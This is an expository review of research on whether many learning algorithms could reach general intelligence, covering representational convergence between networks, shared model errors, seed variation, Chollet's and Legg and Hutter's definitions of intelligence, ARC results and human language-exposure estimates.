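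Attention also resembles looking up neighbours in a table. It gives each earlier token a weight proportional to exp(q·k), where q is the current token's query and k is the earlier token's key. If all the keys have the same length, this is proportional to exp(−|q − k|²/2), so tokens whose keys are closest to the query get the most weight, as the nearest examples do in a kernel rule. But a nearest-neighbour table looks up training examples using a fixed measure of similarity, while a transformer looks up tokens in the current text using a measure it has learned, and repeats this over many layers. The two may agree on a question that closely matches a stored example but give unrelated answers to one that doesn't.

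The brain's neurons communicate in brief pulses, and nobody knows what rule changes the connections between them, so the brain's learning algorithm can't yet be fully compared with a language model's. But a person and a language model can both make a verb agree with a distant noun, so some of what they have learned must have similar effects.

### One algorithm or many

Some researchers think there is essentially one workable algorithm for general intelligence. They accept that nobody could have said in advance which approach would succeed, but argue that everything that did succeed is a minor variation on one method, in which a large network learns to predict data and then improves through reinforcement learning. They cite as partial evidence how little architecture has mattered over the past decade. Supporters of the many-algorithms claim cite the same fact, since a dozen architectures that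 perform equally well can be counted as a dozen algorithms or as versions of one. Supporters of the one-algorithm view admit that nobody has defined "essentially different" precisely enough to settle this.

Gwern Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, describes intelligence as a search over Turing machines, which are idealised computer programs. In his view, there is no master algorithm, only a huge number of special cases that a brain or network has learned, and a more intelligent system has the computing power to search more and longer programs. He compares this with graphics processors, where a new one trains much better networks than an old one because it does more multiplications, not because it multiplies in a better way. He adds that one can typically take a large model and extract a small one that does a particular task equally well.

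These two views can both fit the same evidence, because one is about the single search procedure and the other is about the many programs it finds. A believer in one algorithm could agree that a trained network contains thousands of specialised programs, and Branwen could agree that gradient descent found them all. Both would also expect larger networks to do better.

In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Karnofsky asked whether the brain relies on a small number of algorithms. Marblestone, a neuroscientist, distinguished learning rules, which turn fairly random wiring into useful circuits, from the computations that the finished circuits perform. One learning rule can therefore produce a great many computations. He thought it least plausible that all parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, share a computation, more plausible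 that they share a learning rule, and most plausible that they share a way of communicating.

Marblestone guessed that intelligence might rest on 20 or 30 basic processes. He still called that a small number, because scientists could hope to understand them all. He was also working on the idea that the brain applies one powerful learning rule, similar to backpropagation, to many different internal objectives. His view conflicts with the one-algorithm view. If a system needs most of those processes from the start, few simple learners will succeed, however much data they get, but many might if a general learner can acquire the processes from data. We can't tell from the brain which is true, because it shows that one design works but not which of its parts are necessary.

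*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* cites specialisation in the brain as evidence that people have many narrow abilities rather than one general one. Damage to one region can leave people unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition has the reverse effect. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The post also notes, however, that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille. A general learning rule could produce specialised regions by training each on different data, so specialisation in an adult brain is weak evidence about the rule that produced it.

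A better test would be whether learning transfers between fields. According to the post, if intelligence comes from one compact algorithm, a system that improves at one kind of prediction should improve at many others. If intelligence is a collection of narrow abilities, the system will have to learn each field separately.

The record of successes is also a biased sample. Researchers mostly build on what already works and favour designs that run fast on existing chips. If all the successful systems look alike, this could mean either that nothing else works or that researchers have tried little else at the same scale.

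### Measuring similarity inside two networks

The claim that different networks converge, which Betker first asserted about image generators, is easier to test than a claim about how many algorithms are possible. One way to test it is to compare the networks' internal representations, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces when a network processes a picture or sentence. The numbers in two networks have no common meaning, so researchers can't compare them directly. Instead, they check whether items with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

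Suppose two networks process the same 1,024 items. For each item, the researcher finds its ten nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many appear in both lists. Averaging over all n items gives the mutual nearest-neighbour score:

score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of k nearest neighbours of item i in networks A and B. The score is 1 if the two sets match for every item. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 in this example. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model pictures and the language model their captions.

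*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this method to argue that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely in which items were neighbours. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, because it treats pictures and text as different projections of the same world.

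Huh and colleagues propose three causes. A network that must solve more tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and a bias towards simplicity rules out complicated alternatives. They also prove convergence in an idealised case. A contrastive learner trains by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. With enough data and successful training, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

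log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

If two things each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, they appear together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9. The result is the same whether the learner sees the scenes or reads about them, as long as every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one description. Real captions leave things out, and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech, so the proof covers only the information that pictures and text share.

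Huh and colleagues conclude that scale is "sufficient, but not necessarily efficient", which is close to the claim that many algorithms could in principle reach high intelligence given enough data. But the highest agreement between language and vision models in their main test was only about 0.16. That is far above chance, though most of each item's neighbours still differed between the two models.

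### Objections and later tests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers increase accidental similarity. Deeper networks provide more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers commonly report only the best match. If one network has 24 layers and the other 32, the reported match is the best of 768 comparisons. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, recalculated the best match and counted only similarity above what shuffled pairs usually produce.

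Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the measures tested, compares all the similarities among the items at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement.

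In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned measuring similarity by whether two models pick the same nearest neighbours. Among only 1,024 captioned pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour for a photograph of a car simply because there are few other cars. Given millions of pictures, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. For one pair of models, the agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the models did agree on broad categories. Among recent language models, better results on reasoning tests also no longer went with greater similarity to the vision model.

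These results weaken the Platonic hypothesis more than the convergence version, which concerns learners with the same data. Vision models and language models have very different data. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision models with each other, or language models with each other, the nearest-neighbour scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Six language models agreed closely even on how to order items within a single category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. However, agreement within one type of data may be weaker evidence about the world. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out that stronger models trained on the same data may become alike because they are better at learning that dataset's quirks.

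*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that agreement between models extends beyond local neighbours. For each model, the paper linked all the items with the shortest possible network of connections, called a minimum spanning tree, and found that more capable models shared more of the links. Much of this agreement disappeared when the lengths of the links also had to match. Every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that these links made up about 88% of the shared links in the vision and language models it studied. Comparing the trees therefore mostly repeated the neighbour test.

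Shi and colleagues think these studies disagree largely because some apply stricter standards than others. Two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on all distances. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend, because it is applied to the best-matching of many layer pairs. When they compared fixed layers, CKA still rose with the size of the language models. It is therefore still unclear whether networks are converging on the same overall arrangement.

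Chemistry offers a more favourable case. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven independently trained models of the forces between atoms. When the researchers translated the models' internal coordinates into a common system, they found the same periodic organisation of the elements in all seven, despite different architectures and training data. Architectures can still differ in how much data they need to reach a similar organisation. The force-field networks of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh needed very different amounts of data to improve.

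Even strong similarity between networks would not show what they have converged on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that matching internal patterns don't by themselves show that networks represent the same reality. It suggests a more modest reading, that the networks share a statistical model of whatever produced their observations, which is all the convergence version of the claim requires.

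### Matching the visual cortex

A brain differs from a neural network much more than another neural network does. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that if brains share the representation that AI models are converging on, larger models and those trained on more kinds of task should match brain activity better.

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) ran the widest test of this for vision in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. They studied more than 600 models using eight sets of brain recordings from people and macaques looking at images. For each model, they fitted a weighted sum of its internal features to the brain's responses to some of the images, then measured how well that sum predicted the responses to others. They adjusted the scores for noise in the recordings.

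With little training data, architecture made a large difference. CORnet-S, a recurrent convolutional network modelled on the visual system, matched the brain well after minimal training, while vision transformers matched it poorly. As data and compute increased, the gaps narrowed and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. This is good evidence that more data can make up for a less suitable inductive bias. But the match to the brain levelled off for all architectures, so more of the same training would probably not have produced a complete model of the visual cortex.

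The models may also have drawn level without becoming alike. Suppose two models' predictions each have a correlation of 0.7 with a brain signal. Their correlation with each other could be as low as

0.7² − (1 − 0.7²) = −0.02

so they might be capturing entirely different parts of the signal. Training the models on brain recordings as well as images usually improved the match further, which shows that ordinary training had left out something the networks could learn.

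### Shared mistakes

Accurate models must agree on most questions because they give the same right answers, so their mistakes are better evidence of whether they really differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Set of models | Number of models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
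|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate language models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different base architectures. This fits Banko and Brill's finding that their learners' mistakes overlapped more as the data grew. But nearly all large language models are transformers trained on overlapping web text, and some learn from the output of others. On the Helm leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Those two models seem more likely to share an origin than to have converged. Some questions also have a tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key, which would lead even very different learners to choose the same answer and be marked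 wrong.

Models also share errors outside general exams. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Surprising outcomes cause part of any such correlation by making all forecasters wrong in the same direction, but this affects people too.

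The format of a test can hide shared failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found some open-ended mathematics and coding problems that all of them got wrong. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was almost always right, even on questions from the same set of science problems that every model had got wrong in open-ended form. This is weak evidence of varied ability, because if 67 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is about four in a billion.

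### Training the same learner twice

Researchers can measure how far training converges by training the same learner repeatedly on the same dataset and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. If two runs behave differently, the learner and the data together do not fully determine behaviour.

Different training runs of the same model usually reach similar average scores. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found that most developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model each averaged between 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of tests. Scores on individual tests can vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences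 in accuracy among runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, although perplexity was relatively stable.

Some of that variation is luck rather than a difference in ability. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) split a set of test images in half and trained many networks that differed only in their random seed. After long training, a network that did unusually well on one half was hardly more likely than the rest to do well on the other half. The networks got different images right, but none was much better overall.

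Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the runs' full predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the extra loss from using one run's probabilities to predict words drawn from another's. The predictions started out almost identical, because each run gave every word about the same probability. Early in training they became sharply more alike, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models came back together faster, and the smallest never did. The runs agreed most on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", and less on rare words and on words that carry most of the meaning. This supports the convergence version for large models, but the support is weakest for the words that probably depend most on knowledge.

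Reinforcement learning could make runs differ more, because each run learns partly from its own attempts. According to informal accounts from AI companies, repeating this phase with a new random seed slightly changed some models' personalities, but this is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The largest differences between training runs appear on inputs unlike the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on sentence pairs like those in training. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

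The copies had learned different programs. As *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains, some used the structure of the sentence, while others mostly checked whether the two sentences contained the same words. Both methods work on most ordinary examples, because a sentence that reuses another's words often follows from it, but they give opposite answers when only the word order has changed.

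A low average error can hide which of the two programs a copy has learned, just as it can hide failures in rare situations. If the two programs agree on every training example, inductive bias and chance determine which one the copy learns.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that changing a network's starting weights or the order of its training data didn't change its accuracy on familiar inputs, but in the most extreme case shifted its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by more than 90%. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) also found such differences between networks and traced them to the training data and the networks' preference for simple rules.

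McCoy and colleagues suggest that making the runs agree may require a stronger inductive bias. That would reduce the variety among learners that the many-algorithms claim depends on. The alternative is to collect examples that rule out the shortcuts, but this requires either knowing which shortcuts to look for or gathering data broad enough to include cases nobody thought of.

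## Whether performance bought with data is intelligence

Broader data can stop a system from relying on shortcuts and so raise its scores, but some researchers deny that this makes the system more intelligent. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019) makes the best-known argument for their view. If Chollet is right, a learner that needs enormous amounts of data isn't another route to high intelligence, because needing so much data is itself a lack of intelligence.

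### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet starts from the point that developers can get a high score on any task they know in advance by supplying knowledge, without building anything that adapts to new tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, used rules and a search procedure that engineers had written and that were useful only for similar board games.

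Developers can also improve a system's performance by supplying data. Chollet's example is a table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. Such a table could master any video game if it stored a dense enough sample of situations. The table uses the nearest-neighbour rule, so Stone's theorem supports this step of Chollet's argument.

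The next step in the argument is that skill gained this way doesn't extend to new kinds of situation. How far the table can generalise depends on its measure of similarity, which adding examples doesn't change. Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play. It beat top players, but within days of its public release, ordinary players had found strategies that reliably defeated it.

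People usually treat skill as a sign of intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess. Someone who plays well must have learned the game, using an ability that would also have helped with many other things. A machine may have reached the same skill without any such ability, so its skill alone doesn't tell us how intelligent it is. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Apart from weights for the value of each task, a task contributes

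skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Both are measured as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program that the system can't derive from its starting knowledge combined with the shortest program for the training situations.

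Suppose a solution takes 1,000 bits to describe, and two learners each start with 100 relevant bits. The first needs 400 bits of experience. The second learns so little from each example that it has to see the same information ten times, so it needs 4,000 bits. The denominator of each score is the starting bits plus experience, divided by the length of the solution, which gives 0.5 for the first learner and 4.1 for the second. If everything else is equal, the second learner scores about an eighth as much as the first.

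On this definition, the claim that many algorithms would reach high intelligence with enough data nearly contradicts itself, because the more data a learner needs, the lower it scores. If data is unlimited and the training examples include every situation the system will ever meet, a program that handles those examples will also pass the test. Generalisation difficulty is then zero, so the score is zero too, however skilful the system becomes.

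The claim still holds where learners differ only modestly in how much data they need. The translation hybrid that needed 8% to 43% more data than its rivals would lose at most about 30% of its score. Chollet counts only information that is relevant and new to the learner, so training on a trillion words of mostly irrelevant text need not lower a learner's score much.

Chollet offers the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 reply written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

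### Answering from a stored table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter explain in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the machine could in theory pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation, without seeming to have any real intelligence. Chollet's formula is consistent with that judgement. It gives the machine a score of zero because the table contains the whole solution from the start, which leaves nothing to generalise to.

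A modern version of the example fills the table with data instead of prepared answers. If the internet were so vast that it contained every question anyone will ever ask, many times over and usually followed by a good answer, a model that only counts which words follow which could do very well in mathematics exams. It would be highly skilled but would have almost no intelligence by Chollet's definition, because with that data it would have nothing new to work out.

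The size of the table shows how far this is from anything possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different 20-token contexts is

50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 10^94

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to hold 10^14 entries. Twenty tokens is only about one sentence, and covering every context of 1,000 tokens would take about 10^4,699 entries.

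Most of these contexts are gibberish that a table could leave out. The corrected floor for Chinchilla, 1.82, means that even an ideal predictor faces the equivalent of about six equally likely choices for each token. This suggests that there are at least 6 × 10^15 plausible passages of 20 tokens, over 4,000 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text, and about 10^79 of 100 tokens.

No feasible system could store all this, so good performance on a wide range of new text is evidence of generalisation. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each has one bit of storage for roughly every 5,700 plausible 20-token passages, so it can do well on most of them only if it uses the same weights for many passages. Legg and Hutter mention David Dowe's proposal to extend the Turing test by also requiring the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject, which would rule out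 Block's table.

The argument doesn't show how far the generalisation reaches. A nearest-neighbour table of feasible size also handles situations it hasn't stored if they are close to ones it has, and real count tables fall back on shorter phrases when a long one is missing. If a test is narrow and its designers have published similar questions, a model might pass by adapting stored answers. Good performance is therefore stronger evidence when the problems are unlike anything in the training data.

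### Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, as in Solomonoff's bound, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit description.

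Legg and Hutter reply to Block that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. On this definition, performance that comes from data is intelligence if it is broad enough. A table that covers one video game would score badly because it would fail in almost every other environment.

Data efficiency affects an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure because the agent earns rewards while it is still learning. Suppose an environment spreads its total reward of 1 evenly over 1,000 rounds, and an agent earns nothing until it works out what to do. An agent that needs 10 rounds earns 0.99, and one that needs 900 earns 0.10. Legg and Hutter note that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from past data. They leave out only how efficiently it uses computing resources, arguing that a rat with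 human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

The score therefore depends on what we treat as the agent. An untrained transformer that had to learn everything within each environment would earn little reward in most of them. A trained model starts with everything it learned beforehand, and the formula doesn't account for how much data that took. People who say that performance is all that matters usually mean the trained model's performance on human tasks. Those tasks may carry almost no weight in the formal measure, since an environment with human languages and institutions probably needs a very long description.

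### Learning from the context

The same choice arises with Chollet's definition. In Chollet's terms, the training procedure (the learner) is the "intelligent system" and the trained network (the learned program) is a "skill program", a frozen product of the system's intelligence. But a learned program can sometimes learn too. If a prompt explains the rules of an invented game and shows a few moves, a large language model can often play it without any change to its weights. This in-context learning may need only a handful of examples, even if pretraining took trillions of tokens.

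A defender of the many-algorithms claim can therefore apply Chollet's formula to the trained model and count its pretraining as priors. Only priors relevant to the task lower the score, so a model trained on the whole internet could still score well on the invented game if its training data contained nothing similar. A learner that needs vast amounts of data could then produce a program that needs very little data to learn a new task, which would remove most of the conflict between the claim and Chollet's definition.

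The usual objection is that in-context learning is a product of the training data. A model may seem to learn a new rule when it is recognising a pattern that appeared thousands of times in that data. *ARC Prize 2025*, a technical report from January 2026, similarly described the performance of the reasoning models of the time as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage".

How an ability was acquired doesn't determine how general it is. People learn calculus faster after years of schooling, but they are still learning it. Defenders of in-context learning also compare pretraining to evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains that learn quickly. The comparison is imperfect because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to record our ancestors' experiences. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, which leaves much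 more room for memorised material.

The objection is right, though, that not every learner can learn in context. A count table with a short window can't use a rule explained a page earlier. A table covering every possible context would seem to learn from its prompts, but only because it had stored what follows every such explanation. The relevant question for Chollet's purposes is whether a model of feasible size learns quickly when its training data contain little that would help.

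### Unfamiliar games

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure this. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people have from early childhood, for example that objects persist and can be counted.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test, every leading model scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

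| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The number of actions matters more for Chollet's definition than the percentage of games solved, because each action is a piece of experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

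These figures depend on how the testers connected the model to the games. With ARC Prize's standard software, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored at most 62.7%. With OpenAI's own adapter, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, it scored up to 99.9%. The weights were the same in both cases, so part of what Astra had learned from a game was in this stored record. In its notes, Astra used its own shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves.

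On Chollet's definition, this is strong evidence that a trained model can acquire new skills efficiently, at least in games of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about the efficiency of the learner that produced the model. A developer can also train a model on many similar games, so hiding the test games doesn't guarantee that the type of game is unfamiliar. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as a general intelligence, noting that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

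ARC also tests only one short episode of learning at a time. *Continual-ARC* (2026) proposes a long stream of tasks, including new versions of earlier ones, to test whether a system keeps and reuses what it has learned. An agent that learned each game in a few minutes but had to relearn it the next day would do well on ARC but badly on such a stream.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the best models' success on ARC counts as success in a new set of environments, even if the models practiced on similar games. Under either definition, we can learn little from the scores about how many different learners could reach high intelligence, because the models in the table differ in data and size as well as design, and nobody has trained a very different learner on the same data.

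### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems are a good test of whether a system merely stores answers, because a model that could recall the solution to an exam question can't recall a proof that nobody has written. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent cases. One is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The other is the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and now has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

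Scores on mathematics benchmarks are weaker evidence of this kind. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but the people who set those problems already knew the answers.

Automatic checking lets a system try many arguments and discard the ones that fail, but this can't by itself explain how the system found the proofs. There are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and real proofs can be far longer. The roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI ran on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours could have examined only a negligible fraction of these texts, so the model must have learned a great deal about which steps are likely to help.

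That knowledge still came largely from human mathematics. A new proof may combine known techniques in a new way, and it can be hard to establish where the ideas came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

For Legg and Hutter, a system that proves theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades is highly capable in that field, regardless of what it read beforehand. The proofs are weaker evidence of breadth, because few other fields have such a reliable way to check an answer. Chollet's formula gives a less definite result, because generalisation difficulty is high when the solution wasn't in the training data, but the model has also had far more relevant experience than any mathematician could get in a lifetime. The proofs show that the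 system isn't just looking up stored answers, but they don't show that it learns efficiently.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly and colleagues tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four that differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model attempted every question six times. The five best models averaged about 97% on a single try, with individual scores from 96% to 98%. The researchers then estimated how often a model would be right every time if it tried each question in a family four times, for 16 tries in total. By this standard, the same five models averaged 86%.

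A large drop is expected when a model has to be right on all 16 tries. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

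The choice of questions also lowered the scores, because the exam included only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered incorrectly at least once. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had kept only those that at least three of four testers solved. Nobody tested people on the repeated and varied versions, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

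About 73% of the wrong answers involved errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. People and models tended to find different categories hard. Human testers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, where the models were weak. Which questions are elementary therefore depends partly on what a system starts with, and people start with a visual system that evolution has shaped.

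Kelly and colleagues found some direct evidence that the model relied on familiar material. In about 8% of its wrong answers, it solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A system that looked up the nearest stored example would make errors like these, but most of the wrong answers were of other kinds.

On Chollet's definition, neither the 97% nor the 86% measures intelligence, because the exam tests skills the models already have, not how quickly they acquire new ones. The altered puzzles come closest to measuring it, since they show a model failing to adapt to a small change. On Legg and Hutter's definition, the failures directly lower a model's score, but how much depends on the environment. A model that is right 97% of the time loses only 3% of the total reward if each answer is rewarded separately. The 86% is more relevant when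 one mistake in 16 steps fails the whole task.

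## How much data is enough

Whether many different algorithms could reach high intelligence in practice depends on how much data they need and how much developers can get. People are the obvious benchmark for the amount needed, because they become intelligent after hearing and reading far fewer words than language models are trained on.

### Words heard and words trained on

*How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates how many words a person encounters in a lifetime. Students who wore microphones spoke about 16,000 words a day. If they heard as many from other people, they would encounter 11.7 million words a year in conversation, or 234 million by the age of 20. The study also makes estimates for two extreme cases, someone who watches television constantly and someone who reads for 16 hours a day at 300 words a minute.

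Leading AI companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, but figures exist for some open models. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Meta trained Llama 3-70B on 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the usual 20. That comes to 14 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at the study's rate of 0.8 words per token.

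| Language input up to the age of 20 | Words | Llama 3-70B's training text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 234 million | 48,000 |
| Constant television | 545 million | 21,000 |
| Reading 16 hours a day | 2.1 billion | 5,300 |

Someone who talks normally and reads for an hour a day from age six will have heard or read roughly 310 million words by 20. Llama 3's training text is about 36,000 times as long. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which raises the ratio to about 93,000. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes that a child hears 30,000 words a day. At that rate, hearing all of Llama 3's training text would take a million years.

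### Whether the comparison is fair

A common objection is that a newborn isn't an untrained model, so pretraining should perhaps be compared with evolution and childhood together. The usual reply is that the genome, at 750 megabytes, is too small to record what our ancestors experienced. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* estimates how much a person learns about their language. That amount would easily fit in the genome, but most of it is the forms and meanings of particular words, which differ between languages, so a child has to learn them from experience.

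However, a small genome could greatly reduce the data a learner needs. The rule about rotating molecules takes only a few lines of code, yet building it in made force-field networks improve much faster with data. Genes might encode comparable rules about how neurons connect and what they learn to predict. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) defends a version of this view for language. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, and the paper cites their success in learning language from so little data as evidence that they choose among a limited range of possible grammars.

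If evolution gave people a better inductive bias, the human case is evidence against the in-practice version, because a better learner can need thousands of times less text. If evolution counts as training data instead, the gap may be much smaller, but nobody knows how to express that data in tokens. The genome's size favours the first interpretation, because 750 megabytes can hold a good learning procedure more easily than a large body of knowledge.

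People also see, hear and touch things, and how much data this adds depends on how one counts it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, has argued that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. Over 20 years of waking life, that is about 8 × 10^14 bytes, some 15 times as much as the text Llama 3 trained on. But Villalobos and colleagues treat a second of video as equivalent to about 30 tokens, which makes 20 years of sight only 13 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Llama 3's training set. The raw byte count surely exaggerates what a child learns from sight, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. People born blind also learn to speak and reason well, so a huge volume of visual data can't be necessary, though touch and hearing may provide some of the same information.

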